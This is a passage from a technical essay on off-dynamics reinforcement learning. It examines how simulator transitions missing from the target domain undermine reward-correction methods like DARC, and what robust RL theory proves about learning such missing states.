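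- **Mismatch on shared support:** γ r_max/(1 − γ)² × E_ρtar [ Σ |∫ (P_tar − P_src) ds'| ], with one integral for each interval of S¹
- **Support deficiency:** γ/(1 − γ) × E_ρtar [ ∫ P_tar |V_src| ds' ], taken over S⁰

The printed proof has two errors. One is that its two terms omit outcomes that only the source can produce, because the sets S¹ and S⁰ both lie within the target's support. Suppose an action always leads to a state worth 100 in the source and to a different state, worth 0, in the target. S¹ is then empty, and S⁰ contains only the state worth 0. Both terms are zero for this action, although the true one-step gap is −100.

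The other error is that the absolute value is outside the integral, so positive and negative differences cancel before it is applied. For example, if the source density is 1 on the interval from 0 to 1, and the target density is 1.9 on the lower half and 0.1 on the upper half, the integrated difference is 0.95 + 0.05 − 1 = 0. But if states in the lower half are worth 0 and those in the upper half 100, the average value is 50 in the source and 5 in the target. The same cancellation occurs whenever the two densities share a single interval as their support, because each integrates to 1, so the proposition, read literally, implies that such a simulator always predicts returns correctly.

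A small change fixes both errors. The first term should contain ∫ |P_tar − P_src| ds', taken over every next state the source can produce, whether or not the target can produce it. The corrected bound follows directly from the telescoping lemma, holds for any two sets of dynamics, and stays finite when the KL bound is infinite. The paper's central idea therefore still holds. Its experiments do not depend on the printed formula.

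The name of the second term, support deficiency, is misleading, however. In the corridor, the repaired bound is 83.2 + 0 for the walking agent and 472 + 467 for the climbing one. The ditch causes the walking agent's loss, yet the second term is zero because it multiplies the missing probability by the size of the ditch's value, which is 0. The whole loss appears in the first term, through the 5% of probability missing from the short route. Subtracting 1 from every reward would leave the true loss at 83.2 but raise the deficiency term from 0 to 83.2. A small deficiency term therefore doesn't guarantee that the missing states are safe.

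### What a neural network does in a state it has never seen

In the ditch, a source-trained network can only extrapolate, and the target return depends on how it does so.

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and output zero for negative ones. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) showed that outside the range of the training data, the predictions of simple ReLU networks quickly become linear along any direction from the origin. Suppose a value network's only input is the agent's position, and it assigns 90 to the long route at 0 metres and 100 to the short route at 1 metre. A straight line through these values gives the ditch, at 1.3 metres, a value of 103, which is more than any agent can earn. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) cites related work showing that ReLU networks can be arbitrarily confident far from their data, but warns against applying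 such results to other units. A single GELU unit, a smoother alternative, levels off in one direction, but a network of GELU units diverged in both directions.

Networks with many inputs, such as the pixels of an image, often behave differently. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text networks on eight datasets. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs moved towards a constant, usually close to the best single guess one could make without seeing the input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's fixed bias terms dominated the output. The pattern did not hold for some inputs, including those designed to fool the network. None of the experiments involved reinforcement learning, so applying the finding to the ditch is a conjecture.

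If it does apply, a value network trained on the short route would estimate the ditch's value at about 100. This does no harm during source training, because no source transition leads to the ditch, but it matters once the agent starts to learn from target data. A recorded slip would update the value of the short route using the network's estimate for the ditch, and an estimate of 100 would make the slip seem harmless.

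A policy network whose output reverted to a constant would choose "walk" and "climb" about as often as it did in training. The two actions are interchangeable on both routes, so this frequency could be anything. The target return depends on it as follows.

| Chance of climbing at each step in the ditch | Return on the short route in the target |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95.3 |
| 50% | 91.1 |
| 10% | 68.8 |
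| 1% | 28.7 |
| 0% | 16.8 |

An agent that chooses between the two actions with equal probability in the ditch still does slightly better than one that takes the long route. It would break even with about a 44% chance of choosing the action other than "walk". The large losses come from agents that consistently choose "walk". Since nothing in the source favours either action, two agents with identical training scores could differ by 78.5 in target return, perhaps only because their networks started from different random weights.

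### When the omission does little harm

The lemma weights each one-step gap by occupancy, so a missing transition does not lower a policy's return if the policy never takes the agent where the transition occurs. If the long route gave a reward of 1 per step and the short route 0.9, the source-trained agent would take the long route and get a return of 100 in both domains. The half-cheetah task with the obstacle may be another such case.

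However, the lemma compares one policy across two domains, so it does not show what return a better policy would have achieved. If a door opens in the real building but not in the simulator, an agent that walks around it gets the same return in both, and its designers may never learn of the shortcut.

Missing transitions also lower the return less when the agent has learned to act in the resulting state after reaching it another way. With the loose plank on the long route, an agent learns to climb during training, so the slip itself is the only remaining loss. The agent can still choose the wrong route. If the long route in the original corridor gave a reward of 0.97 per step, its return would be 97, and an agent that could climb would be wrong to prefer the short route, with a return of 95.3, but would lose only 1.7 by doing so.

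The simulator's errors can affect the choice of policy when they are larger for some policies than for others. Lobel and Parr show that the loss from training in the wrong model is at most the sum of two errors: the model's error in estimating the return of the policy that is best in the model, and its error for the policy that is actually best. In the corridor, the source overrates the walking agent by 83.2 and the climbing one by 4.7, and the loss is the difference, 78.5. A fault that lowered every policy's return by the same amount would make the simulator's predictions wrong but would not change which policy scores highest in it.

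Easy recovery may explain one result from Le Pham Van and colleagues. They compared their method with fine-tuning, which trains an agent in the source and then continues training for a limited number of steps in the target. Their method won nine of twelve tests. The other three were all on the half cheetah, where fine-tuning did better when the source and target overlapped least. Their explanation is that the half cheetah never "dies". In their walker task, by contrast, the episode ends as soon as the robot's body drops too low or tilts too far, so it cannot recover from a fall. They did not test this explanation separately, for example by letting the walker get up again.

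## Why density ratios and reward corrections miss uncovered transitions

Off-dynamics methods often take the simulator as given and compensate for its errors during training. DARC (Domain Adaptation with Rewards from Classifiers), the algorithm from the 2020 paper, does this by changing the rewards, and several later methods reuse its correction. The correction discourages the agent from relying on transitions that only the source can produce. It does much less about transitions that only the target can produce, because DARC computes it on source experience alone.

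### From matching trajectories to correcting rewards

A trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions in one episode. Eysenbach and colleagues start from a desired distribution over trajectories in the target:

p(τ) ∝ P(s₁) × Π P_tar(s'|s,a) × exp(Σ r(s,a))

A trajectory has a high probability under p if the target's dynamics make it likely and it earns a lot of reward. An agent practising in the source produces a different distribution:

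q(τ) = P(s₁) × Π P_src(s'|s,a) π(a|s)

DARC looks for the policy that minimizes the KL divergence of q relative to p. The starting distributions cancel in the ratio q/p, and the two sets of dynamics leave a difference of logarithms. Minimizing the divergence is therefore the same as maximizing

E_src [ Σ ( r(s,a) + Δr(s,a,s') + H(π) ) ], with Δr = log P_tar(s'|s,a) − log P_src(s'|s,a)

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a bonus for keeping its choices random. Δr is the reward correction, the logarithm of the density ratio. It is zero for a transition that is equally likely in both domains and negative for one that is more likely in the source. If the agent walks through a spot where the real building has a wall, Δr is minus infinity.

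This divergence, which the paper calls the reverse KL, is an average over source trajectories, so a transition that the source never makes contributes nothing to it. The KL in the opposite direction would average over target trajectories and would be infinite for any policy that could slip into the ditch.

### Estimating the correction with two classifiers

Engineers rarely know the transition probabilities of either domain, so DARC estimates Δr from samples. It trains two classifiers to guess whether a sample came from the source or the target. One receives the whole transition (s, a, s') and the other only the state and action. By Bayes' rule,

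Δr = log [ p(target|s,a,s') / p(source|s,a,s') ] − log [ p(target|s,a) / p(source|s,a) ]

The subtraction removes the effect of how often each domain's data contain the state-action pair. Suppose the agent has taken 1,000 steps on the short route in the source, all of which ended on the route, and 100 in the target, 95 of which did. The odds that a step ending on the route came from the target are 95 to 1,000. The odds for any step starting there, wherever it ended, are 100 to 1,000. Dividing the first odds by the second gives 0.95, the correct density ratio. DARC did considerably worse when Eysenbach and colleagues removed the second classifier.

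Training repeats five steps:

1. The agent acts in the source, and DARC stores the transitions.
2. On every tenth iteration, it also acts in the target, and DARC stores those transitions separately.
3. Both classifiers train on samples from the two stores, with Gaussian noise added to their inputs.
4. DARC adds Δr to the reward of each source transition.
5. The policy trains on the source transitions with the corrected rewards, using soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that includes the entropy bonus.

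The noise is meant to stop the classifiers from memorizing the few target transitions. On a simulated arm, DARC performed poorly with little or no noise and with too much. Eysenbach and colleagues used a standard deviation of 1 throughout and did not tune it. They also found training slightly more stable when they left out the correction at first, usually for 100,000 iterations.

Target data enter only at step 3. The policy never trains on them.

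### The corridor with corrected rewards

On the short route, every source transition ends on the route, so Δr is always log 0.95, or −0.051. The corrected reward is 0.949 per step, which gives the short route a value of 94.9. The correction is zero on the long route, so its value stays at 90. The entropy bonus is the same on both routes and can be ignored. DARC therefore trains the agent to take the short route without ever training it in the ditch, so the agent's return in the target could be anything from 16.8 to 95.3.

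Recording slips in the target does not solve this. The first classifier would learn that a step into the ditch always comes from the target, so the estimated Δr for that step would be large and positive. But DARC adds Δr only to source transitions, none of which is a slip. The policy would not train on the target data even if they showed that "climb" works.

The correction depends on how much probability is missing. Averaged over next states, Δr is minus the KL divergence of the source relative to the target. If the unsupported mass is u, this average is at most log(1 − u), so the penalty is at least 0.051 when u is 5%, at least 0.69 at 50%, and infinite at 100%. However, the penalty does not depend on where the missing probability goes. The table shows how frequent slips must be before the long route becomes the better choice.

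| Basis for choosing a route | Slip probability above which the long route wins |
|---|---|
| True return of an agent that walks in the ditch | 0.11% |
| True return of an agent that climbs | 11.2% |
| DARC's corrected rewards | 9.5% |

DARC's threshold is close to the right one for an agent that climbs, but only because such an agent loses about one step's reward per slip and that reward happens to be 1. Halving every reward would not change which policy is best, but it would make the corrected values 44.9 for the short route and 45 for the long one, so DARC would train the agent to take the long route.

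The score of 94.9 is also the reward of 100 for a path that never slips plus the logarithm of the probability of never slipping in 100 steps, ln(0.95^100) ≈ −5.1. DARC therefore scores the short route by the one path in about 170 that never slips. This optimism comes partly from the desired distribution, in which a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward. A path that earns 100 gets e^50 times the weight of an equally likely path that earns 50. The paper's appendix shows that DARC maximizes a lower bound on an objective of this kind, which can favour risky behaviour. It also suggests that the bound may be less prone to this than the objective itself.

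### What the theorem guarantees

Assumption 1 is that the expected returns of π*, the best policy for the target, differ between the source and the target by at most 2R_max √(ε/2), where R_max is the largest return of any trajectory. Under this assumption, Theorem 4.1 guarantees that the expected return of DARC's policy in the target is at most 4R_max √(ε/2) below that of π*. The returns in the theorem include the entropy bonus.

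In the proof, a policy belongs to the "no exploit" set if its KL divergence of source relative to target, summed along source trajectories, is at most ε. For a suitable ε, maximizing the corrected reward is equivalent to maximizing the ordinary source reward within this set. By Pinsker's inequality, the source and target returns of any policy in the set differ by at most 2R_max √(ε/2). DARC's policy does at least as well in the source as any other policy in the set, including π*. Moving both policies to the target can lower the return of DARC's policy by this amount and raise that of π* by the same amount, which gives the factor of 4. The proof assumes that π* belongs to the set, which is a stronger condition than the printed Assumption 1.

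In the corridor, π* takes the short route and climbs out of the ditch. Over an undiscounted 100-step episode, it earns 100 in the source and about 95 in the target. Its divergence totals 100 × 0.051 = 5.1, the same as for any policy on the short route, so it belongs to the no-exploit set along with DARC's policy. Assumption 1 therefore holds in both its printed and its stronger form. The full-support assumption fails, but the paper only states it when defining the problem and never uses it in this proof.

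The theorem remains true but is uninformative. With R_max = 100 and ε = 5.1, it allows a shortfall of about 640 in a task where returns lie between 0 and 100. The agent would have to slip less than once in about 80,000 steps for the theorem to limit the shortfall to 10.

### Classifiers when the outcomes do not overlap

A classifier can perfectly separate the sliding block's simulated stopping point of 100 centimetres from the real one of 98, and it can always reduce its training loss further by making its predicted probabilities more extreme. The magnitude of its log-odds therefore grows without limit as training continues, in line with the true Δr of minus infinity. In practice, factors such as early stopping, a penalty on large network weights or noise in the inputs keep the estimate finite.

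With Gaussian noise added to the stopping points, the ideal classifier compares two bell curves centred two centimetres apart. The estimated correction at the simulated stopping point then depends on the noise as follows.

| Standard deviation of the input noise | Estimated Δr |
|---|---|
| None | Falls without limit |
| 1 mm | −200 |
| 1 cm | −2 |
| 10 cm | −0.02 |

The chosen noise level in effect sets the size of the penalty. At 1 millimetre, the correction would overwhelm most rewards, and at 10 centimetres it would hardly matter.

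This sensitivity illustrates the paper's stated limitation that the source dynamics must be "sufficiently stochastic". If simulated and real blocks both stopped at points that varied by several centimetres, the density ratio would be finite and reflect the physics. Adding noise to the classifiers' inputs cannot replace noise in the simulator, because it only blurs the comparison and the agent still trains on blocks that stop at 100 centimetres.

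Noise in the simulator can help by giving the agent practice rather than by making the correction more accurate. Suppose it caused one slip in every 10,000 steps on the short route. The average correction there would still be −0.051, so the choice of route would not change. A simulated slip would even earn a bonus of log(0.05/0.0001) = 6.2, because slips are more common in the target. But the agent would spend some time in the ditch and could learn to climb.

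### Crippled robots and a wall

Eysenbach and colleagues tested DARC on three robots: a seven-joint arm, the half cheetah and a four-legged "ant". Each robot was intact in the source, but in the target one joint received no torque, whatever the agent commanded. They disabled the joint whose loss most harmed a policy trained only in the source. In a fourth task, the half cheetah had an obstacle behind it.

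On three of the four tasks, DARC matched or exceeded the final performance of an agent trained directly in the target while using five to ten times less target experience. Ordinary fine-tuning did equally well on the arm and the crippled half cheetah. Each result is based on three random seeds.

If the physics is deterministic, the crippled robots also violate full support. A command that applies torque to the disabled joint leads to different next states in the source and the target, while a command that applies zero torque to it leads to the same next state in both. The agent loses nothing by restricting itself to zero-torque commands for that joint, because the joint does not work in the target. Measurements on the arm fit this explanation. The average Δr fell while the agent trained without the correction, then rose to about zero after the correction was switched on.

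The obstacle task works in a similar way. It breaks the full-support condition because the robot can bounce off the wall only in the target. Running backwards is easier to learn than running forwards, but the wall stands about three metres behind the starting point. The robot can run through that spot only in the source, and DARC has to discourage this. The wall stops the robot every time, so the unsupported mass there is 1 and the true penalty is infinite, but the robot can avoid it by running forwards. In the corridor, the 5% chance of slipping produces a penalty of only 0.051, which is less than the short route's advantage of 0.1 per step. The main results for the obstacle task used 30 source transitions for every target transition rather than the usual ten.

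Another experiment fits the same pattern. A simulated humanoid could fall without consequence in the source, where every episode lasted 300 steps, but in the target a fall ended the episode. With no task reward, DARC taught the humanoid to stay upright for nearly the whole episode. The transition from a fall to the end of the episode exists only in the target, but it always happens there, so DARC can discourage falls.

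In all of these successes, the difference between the domains produces a large penalty, and a good target policy can avoid it. Neither condition is the same as full support.

### When the best target policy does badly in the source

In *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) reversed the crippled-robot test by freezing a joint in the source and leaving it intact in the target. The best target policy uses a joint that is frozen in the source, so it can do badly there, and Assumption 1 may fail. Their algorithm, DARAIL, is meant for such cases.

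| Robot | Chance that the source joint is frozen | DARC in the source | DARC in the target | DARAIL in the target | Agent trained in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half cheetah | 100% | 6,995 | 4,133 | 7,067 | 8,543 |
| Arm (Reacher) | 100% | −11.2 | −26.3 | −13.7 | −7.2 |
| Ant | 80% | 5,197 | 4,280 | 5,357 | 6,183 |
| Walker | 80% | 3,896 | 2,669 | 4,366 | 3,899 |

DARC's return fell on every robot when the policy moved from the source to the target, but support is missing only for the half cheetah and the arm. For the ant and the walker, the source joint is frozen 80% of the time and works the other 20%, so the source can produce every target transition, with a density ratio of 5. Guo and colleagues chose 80% because when the joint was always frozen, DARC's target return was close to zero and its source trajectories were too poor to imitate.

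They argue that DARC trains an agent to produce trajectories in the source that resemble the best target trajectories, but that the same policy produces different trajectories under the target's dynamics. They also observe that the agent learned arbitrary commands for the frozen joint, and that these commands were harmless in the source but harmful in the target.

An exact correction should have prevented those arbitrary commands. With deterministic physics and a joint that is always frozen, any command that would move the joint in the target has a Δr of minus infinity. The agent would learn to send zero torque and earn the same return in both domains, though it would never learn to use the working joint. The half cheetah therefore probably lost nearly 2,900 points because the classifiers underestimated the correction. Giving Δr more weight usually narrowed the gap between the domains but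 also lowered the target return.

DARAIL starts by running DARC and saving the sequences of states that its policy produces in the source. It then trains a new policy to reproduce those sequences under the target's dynamics, ignoring the original actions. A discriminator network D learns to tell the new policy's state pairs (s, s') from the saved ones. Most training still takes place in the source, and the new policy's reward is

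−log D + ρ (r + log D)

where ρ is the density ratio. When ρ is 1, this is the ordinary reward r. When ρ is near 0, the transition is unlikely in the target and the reward comes almost entirely from the discriminator. The agent takes one step in the target for every 100 in the source.

DARAIL beat DARC on all four robots in the table, and again when gravity in the target was 1.5 times as strong, where the half cheetah scored 4,093 with DARAIL and 653 with DARC. But at half gravity, the ant scored 990 with DARAIL and 2,058 with DARC. On the half cheetah with the frozen joint, simply weighting the training losses by ρ gave 6,934, almost as good as DARAIL's 7,067.

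DARAIL's error bound replaces Assumption 1 with the requirement that ρ never exceeds some finite number W. In the corridor, ρ for a slip is 0.05 divided by 0, so no such W exists. DARAIL's experiments clip the weights to between 0.01 and 100, but clipping would not supply the missing slips. DARAIL would also give the new policy an example it could not follow, because DARC's source trajectories in the corridor are walks along the short route that never include a slip.

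### Weighting simulated data in H2O

Niu, Sharma and colleagues (2022) proposed H2O in *When to Trust Your Simulator*. H2O combines a simulator with a fixed dataset from the target. It learns Q-values, which estimate the return from taking an action in a given state. It lowers the Q-values of simulated samples where the dynamics gap is large and raises those of real data. It also weights each simulated sample's Bellman error, the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation, by the density ratio, which it estimates with classifiers like DARC's.

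In the corridor, the weighting alone would leave the value of the short route at 100. Every simulated sample from that route gets the same weight of 0.95, and multiplying a squared error by a constant does not change where its minimum lies.

H2O also trains on the target data, which can help. If these data include slips and successful climbs, the agent can learn about both, though the simulated data would still dilute the slips. With equal numbers of simulated and real steps on the short route, slips would make up 0.05/1.95 of the weighted data, or 2.6% instead of 5%. Ignoring the adjustments that raise and lower Q-values, an agent that climbs would value the short route at 97.5 instead of 95.3. That error is small, but H2O depends on target data to keep it small, and target data are scarce in most off-dynamics problems.

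### Independent tests and larger shifts

Daoudi, Prieur and colleagues (2023) tested H2O and DARC with only five target trajectories per task in *A Conservative Approach for Few-Shot Transfer in Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*. H2O did so poorly that they left it out of their main comparison, noting that its designers intended it for larger target datasets. They tested DARC on eight tasks and tuned its input noise separately for each.

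DARC clearly improved on source-only training in some tasks, including two with broken joints. But it did much worse on a pendulum with altered gravity (−3,511 against −1,964) and on a four-legged robot whose simulator used a simplified motor model (3.2 against 8.9). On a scale where source-only training scores 0 and training in the target scores 1, DARC's median score was 0.04.

Daoudi and colleagues suggest that DARC handles sharp differences confined to part of the source but not slight differences everywhere. The sliding block shows why that could happen. When friction is slightly wrong, every push has an unsupported mass of 1, the noise determines the size of the penalty, and the two domains may not agree in any useful region.

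Before training DARC and two other methods, they removed target trajectories that performed poorly, to avoid misleading the methods. This matters for missing states because, in the corridor, it could discard the trajectories in which the agent fell into the ditch and stayed there. With only slip-free trajectories left, the estimated correction on the short route would be zero.

More recent tests mostly use DARA, a version of DARC's correction for fixed datasets. *MOBODY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that methods that penalize or discard high-shift source data keep the policy where the domains agree, so it misses high rewards elsewhere. In the corridor with halved rewards, for example, the correction steers the agent away from the short route, even though that route is better for an agent that climbs.

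MOBODY learns a model of the target's dynamics and generates new transitions from it. In its experiments, the source datasets were 200 times as large as the target ones. MOBODY outperformed the baselines by an average of 44% for changes in gravity and friction, and 25% for changes in the robot's shape and joint movement. These averages cover several baselines, so they do not isolate the weakness of reward correction. MOBODY also applies DARA's correction to the source data it reuses, which suggests that the correction can still be useful alongside target-like data.

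In their 2026 comparison, which included DARA, Kim and colleagues found that reusing source transitions directly worked better when the dynamics gap was small, as with changes in gravity. When changes to the robot's body made the gap large, training on generated transitions that imitated the target usually worked better than mixing in the original source data.

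## When theory says the missing part cannot be learned

DARC never trains the agent in the ditch, and for some problems, theorists have proved that no other algorithm could learn more from the same simulator. Most of these proofs come from robust reinforcement learning, which replaces the single unknown target with a set of possible ones.

### Judging a policy by the worst system in a set

In robust reinforcement learning, an engineer specifies a set of possible target dynamics around the source dynamics and judges each policy by its return in the worst member of the set. The best robust policy is the one with the highest worst-case return. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, studied sets based on total variation. For every state and action, the target's next-state distribution may differ from the source's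 by a total variation of at most ρ. The differences at separate state-action pairs are independent of one another, so the best worst-case value still satisfies a Bellman equation:

V(s) = max_a [ r(s,a) + min_P E_P[V(s')] ], where P ranges over all distributions with TV(P, P_src) ≤ ρ

Episodes last H steps, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and there is no discounting, so V also depends on how many steps remain. Earlier papers defined total variation so that the set excluded outcomes missing from the source. Lu and colleagues dropped that restriction.

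The minimum occurs when probability ρ moves from the best next states to the state with the lowest value, whether or not the source can reach that state. With ρ = 0.05, an agent that would walk if it were in the ditch has a 5% chance of slipping into it from the short route, the same as in the corridor's target.

Such sets suit simulators that get most of the probability right. The total variation distance between the sliding block's simulated and real stopping points is 1, so only a set with ρ = 1 would include the real table. That set contains every possible system, so nothing in the source would help to choose between policies.

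### Three kinds of access to the source

What a robust learner can achieve depends on how it gets its data. If it interacts with the source environment, it begins each episode in the starting state and can reach only the states that the source dynamics lead to. With a fixed dataset, it learns from transitions that someone else recorded. With a generative model, it can choose any state and action, and the program returns a sampled next state.

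A generative model avoids the problem of missing states because the learner can sample the result of "climb" in the ditch, even though no run of the simulator gets there. A dataset can also avoid the problem if it covers the states that matter in the worst case, for example because some recordings began in the ditch. Algorithms with proven guarantees exist for both cases.

Engineers who control their simulator's code can often place a robot in any state, which gives them something close to a generative model. But a query about the ditch returns the source's rule for the ditch. Ordinary runs never use that rule, so it may be untested. The guarantees assume it is within ρ of the target's rule. If the programmers never modelled a ditch, the answer could be meaningless.

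### The curse of support shift

Lu and colleagues proved that interaction alone can fail completely. Their example has a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and a bad state, which gives 0. Episodes start in the good state and last three steps. In the source, the good state always leads back to itself. In the bad state, one of two actions leads back to the good state with probability p and the other with a lower probability q. The problem has two versions, which differ only in which action has the higher probability.

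Every source episode stays in the good state and earns 3, whatever the policy, so the source data are identical in both versions. But the worst system in the set sends the agent to the bad state with probability ρ, and there the choice of action matters. The worst-case return falls short of the best possible by

ρ × (p − q) × (probability of choosing the worse action in the bad state)

With ρ = 0.05, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, choosing the worse action lowers the expected return by 0.04 per episode. A learner can do no better than guess, so in at least one of the two versions it loses 0.02 per episode on average, however long it trains.

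Regret is the sum of these shortfalls over K training episodes. Here it measures how badly each successive policy would do in the worst system, since the agent loses no reward during training. If a learner improves steadily, its regret grows more slowly than K, typically in proportion to √K, so its average shortfall tends to zero. In this example the regret is at least 0.02K, so the average shortfall never drops below 0.02. Lu and colleagues extended the example to longer problems and obtained a lower bound proportional to ρHK. They named the obstacle the "curse of support shift".

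The corridor has the same structure. The short route is the good state, the ditch is the bad one, and "walk" and "climb" are the two actions. In a second corridor, "walk" could get the agent out of the ditch while "climb" does not, and nothing in the source would distinguish this corridor from the original.

The corridor also shows that an unavoidable loss can be small. Suppose the only uncertainty is the slip probability, which may be anything up to 5%. An agent that knows how to get out of the ditch has a worst-case return of 95.3. An agent that doesn't know can choose between the two actions at random, which guarantees 91.1, slightly more than the 90 from the long route. This is 4.2 less than the informed agent's return, and no amount of source training reduces that gap. Choosing at random still avoids most of the 78.5 that an agent loses by always walking.

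The obstacle is that the source never reaches the bad state, so another way into that state, such as a loose plank on the long route, would remove it even if the original transition were still missing. Full support is not enough to remove it. Lu and colleagues describe a variant in which the source can produce every transition, but moves from the good state to the bad one with probability only 2^−H, or about once in a billion steps at H = 30. The learner then needs an exponential number of samples to learn anything about the bad state. Lu and colleagues also report an essential flaw in Dong and colleagues' earlier proof that full support is enough for regret to grow only as √K.

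### When the worst state is worthless

Lu and colleagues then looked for a condition that would make interaction sufficient for learning. Their vanishing minimal value assumption requires that at least one state has a worst-case value of zero even under the best policy, and that the agent does not start there. The simplest case is a fail state, which gives no reward and which the agent cannot leave.

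Under this assumption, the probability that moves in the worst case goes to a state that is worth nothing whatever the agent does there, so the learner has no need to visit it. Mathematically,

min over TV(P, P_src) ≤ ρ of E_P[V] = (1 − ρ) × min over P ≤ P_src/(1 − ρ) of E_P[V]

The set on the right contains only distributions that give each outcome at most 1/(1 − ρ) times its source probability. If an outcome has zero probability in the source, it has zero probability in every distribution in the set, so source data are enough to estimate the right-hand side. The factor 1 − ρ acts as extra discounting, much like the model error in Lobel and Parr's analysis.

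Their algorithm, OPROVI-TV (optimistic robust value iteration for total variation), repeats three steps:

1. It estimates the source's transition probabilities by counting the transitions seen so far.
2. Working backwards from the last step, it calculates an upper estimate of each worst-case value, with a bonus for state-action pairs that it has rarely tried.
3. It acts in the source according to the upper estimates, which draws the agent towards unfamiliar pairs, and records what happens.

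With S states and A actions, the algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best worst-case return in a number of episodes of order min(H, 1/ρ) × H²SA/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. When ρ is 0, this matches the best possible rate for ordinary reinforcement learning. A larger set makes learning easier because rewards far in the future count for less when some probability is lost at every step. At H = 100, raising ρ from 0 to 0.05 cuts the first factor from 100 to 20.

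A policy that does best in the worst system of the set can still do badly in the actual target. Suppose the ditch has no exit, which makes it a fail state. With ρ = 0.05 and the corridor's usual discounting, the short route has a worst-case value of 16.8 and the long route 15.1, because the set includes systems in which the agent slips off the long route too. The best robust policy therefore takes the short route and earns 16.8 in the real corridor, where the long route would have earned 90. To avoid this, the engineer would have to allow a larger error on the short route than on the long one, which requires knowing roughly where the simulator is wrong.

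### Robots that fall and robots that get stuck

The assumption holds by design in many simulated tasks. For example, it holds for the walker in Le Pham Van and colleagues' experiments, provided its rewards are never negative, because the episode ends when the walker falls and it can earn nothing afterwards. Ending the episode makes the theorem apply, but it also prevents the agent from learning to get up after a fall, which a real robot may be able to do.

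Lu and colleagues make a similar choice in their warehouse ordering application. Once the backlog of unmet orders passes a threshold, the model enters a fail state with the highest possible cost and stops tracking the stock. They describe this as a conservative simplification. A real warehouse could still place an emergency order at that point, but the policy does not cover that decision.

The assumption is harder to justify for a robot that gets stuck. Being stuck is a fail state if a wheel sinks into sand and no manoeuvre can free it. But if reversing would free it, being stuck is like being in the ditch, and the value of that state depends on whether the robot has learned to reverse.

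The assumption also holds in an intermediate case, where the best manoeuvre in the stuck state works on at most a fraction ρ of attempts. The worst system in the set removes that chance, so the stuck state has a worst-case value of zero. Suppose "climb" worked only 5% of the time in the corridor. An agent that kept trying would earn 54.6 in the target. But with ρ = 0.05, both actions in the ditch have a worst-case value of zero, so a robust learner ranks them equally and may end up with 16.8.

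The assumption needs only one worthless state, which may be unrelated to the gap that matters in practice. If the corridor also had a bottomless pit somewhere, the worst system would send the missing 5% to the pit instead of the ditch. OPROVI-TV would then find a policy that is nearly optimal in the worst case without learning how to leave the ditch. In the real corridor, with its ditch and no slips into the pit, that policy could earn anything from 16.8 to 95.3. I think this is the assumption's main weakness as a guide to practice, because it makes the robust problem solvable without the agent learning the missing skill.

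### How much more often the target visits a state

A year later, He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, replaced the yes-or-no question of support with a graded measure. For a given policy, let d(s) be the probability of being in state s at a certain step in the source, and q(s) the same probability in the worst system for that policy. The supremal visitation ratio is

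C_vr = the largest value of q(s)/d(s) over all policies, steps and states

If the simulator produced a slip once in 10,000 steps and the worst system produced one once in 20 steps, the ratio for the ditch on the first step would be 500. In the original corridor the ratio is infinite, because q is positive in the ditch, where d is zero.

When the ratio C_vr is finite, their algorithm ORBIT (online robust Bellman iteration) can learn by interacting with the source and does not need a fail state. Like OPROVI-TV, it combines worst-case planning with a bonus for unfamiliar actions. For total variation, its regret after many episodes is at most of order √(C_vr S³AH⁴K), ignoring logarithmic factors. They also proved a lower bound of order √(C_vr K) for every algorithm, so the dependence on C_vr and K cannot be improved. The number of episodes needed for a given accuracy is proportional to C_vr,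 so a ratio of 500 requires 500 times as many episodes as a ratio of 1.

Learning becomes impractical when C_vr is very large. He et al. constructed problems in which C_vr is 2^(2A), or about a million with ten actions. The agent almost never sees one critical state in the source but often reaches it in the worst system. While the number of episodes K is below about C_vr, √(C_vr K) is larger than K, so the upper bound allows a constant loss in every episode. As the probability of the critical state in the source approaches zero, this initial period grows without limit, which agrees with the linear regret that Lu et al. found.

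The ratio also explains why fail states help. He and colleagues proved that with a total variation set and a fail state, the worst system never makes a step to any state except the fail state more likely than it is in the source. States that are rare in training therefore stay rare, and there is nothing to learn in the fail state.

That argument does not apply to sets based on KL divergence or on chi-squared divergence, another measure built from probability ratios. ORBIT works with both if C_vr is finite, though the KL version also needs every possible source transition to have at least some minimum probability. But no set of either kind, whatever its radius, can include the corridor's target, because both divergences are infinite when the target produces an outcome that the source cannot. A policy trained on such a set is protected only against changes in how often the source's own outcomes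 occur.

He and colleagues tested how the ratio affects learning on a three-step problem with 1,000 training episodes. As they made the critical state rarer in the source, the learned policy performed further below the best one.

They also used Frozen Lake, a standard grid task in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. In the source, the agent moves in the intended direction 90% of the time and slips sideways otherwise. In the target, the program replaces the chosen action with its opposite on up to 30% of steps. Away from the edges of the grid, this creates missing transitions, because actions in the source never move the agent opposite to the chosen direction. The agent can still reach the cell behind it by choosing another direction, so that cell is not a missing state. The robust policies beat the non-robust one in most of these tests, even though a KL or chi-squared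 set cannot contain a system with reversed moves. The experiment therefore supports robust training for missing transitions, but it doesn't test missing states, such as a ditch that the agent never visits in training.

### Combining source data with practice in the target

All the results so far concern a learner that never acts in the target. In *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, Qu, Shi and colleagues (2024) studied a learner that has a fixed dataset from the source and can also interact with the target. They counted how many target samples it needs to come within ε of the best target policy.

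Without source data, the best known algorithms need about H³SA/ε² target samples. Qu and colleagues proved that source data cannot reduce this number by more than a constant factor in the worst case, ignoring logarithmic terms, if the learner knows only that the source and target dynamics differ by at most α in total variation. The result holds for any amount of source data whenever α is at least 48ε/H², which is only 0.0001 for H = 100 and ε = 1/48.

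This limit has a different cause from the curse of support shift. The difficult targets differ from the source so slightly that detecting the difference takes as many target samples as learning from scratch. Even smaller shifts can be ignored because, by the telescoping lemma, a policy that is optimal in the source is within ε of optimal in the target when α is below about ε/H². At shifts only 48 times larger than this threshold, source data may save almost nothing.

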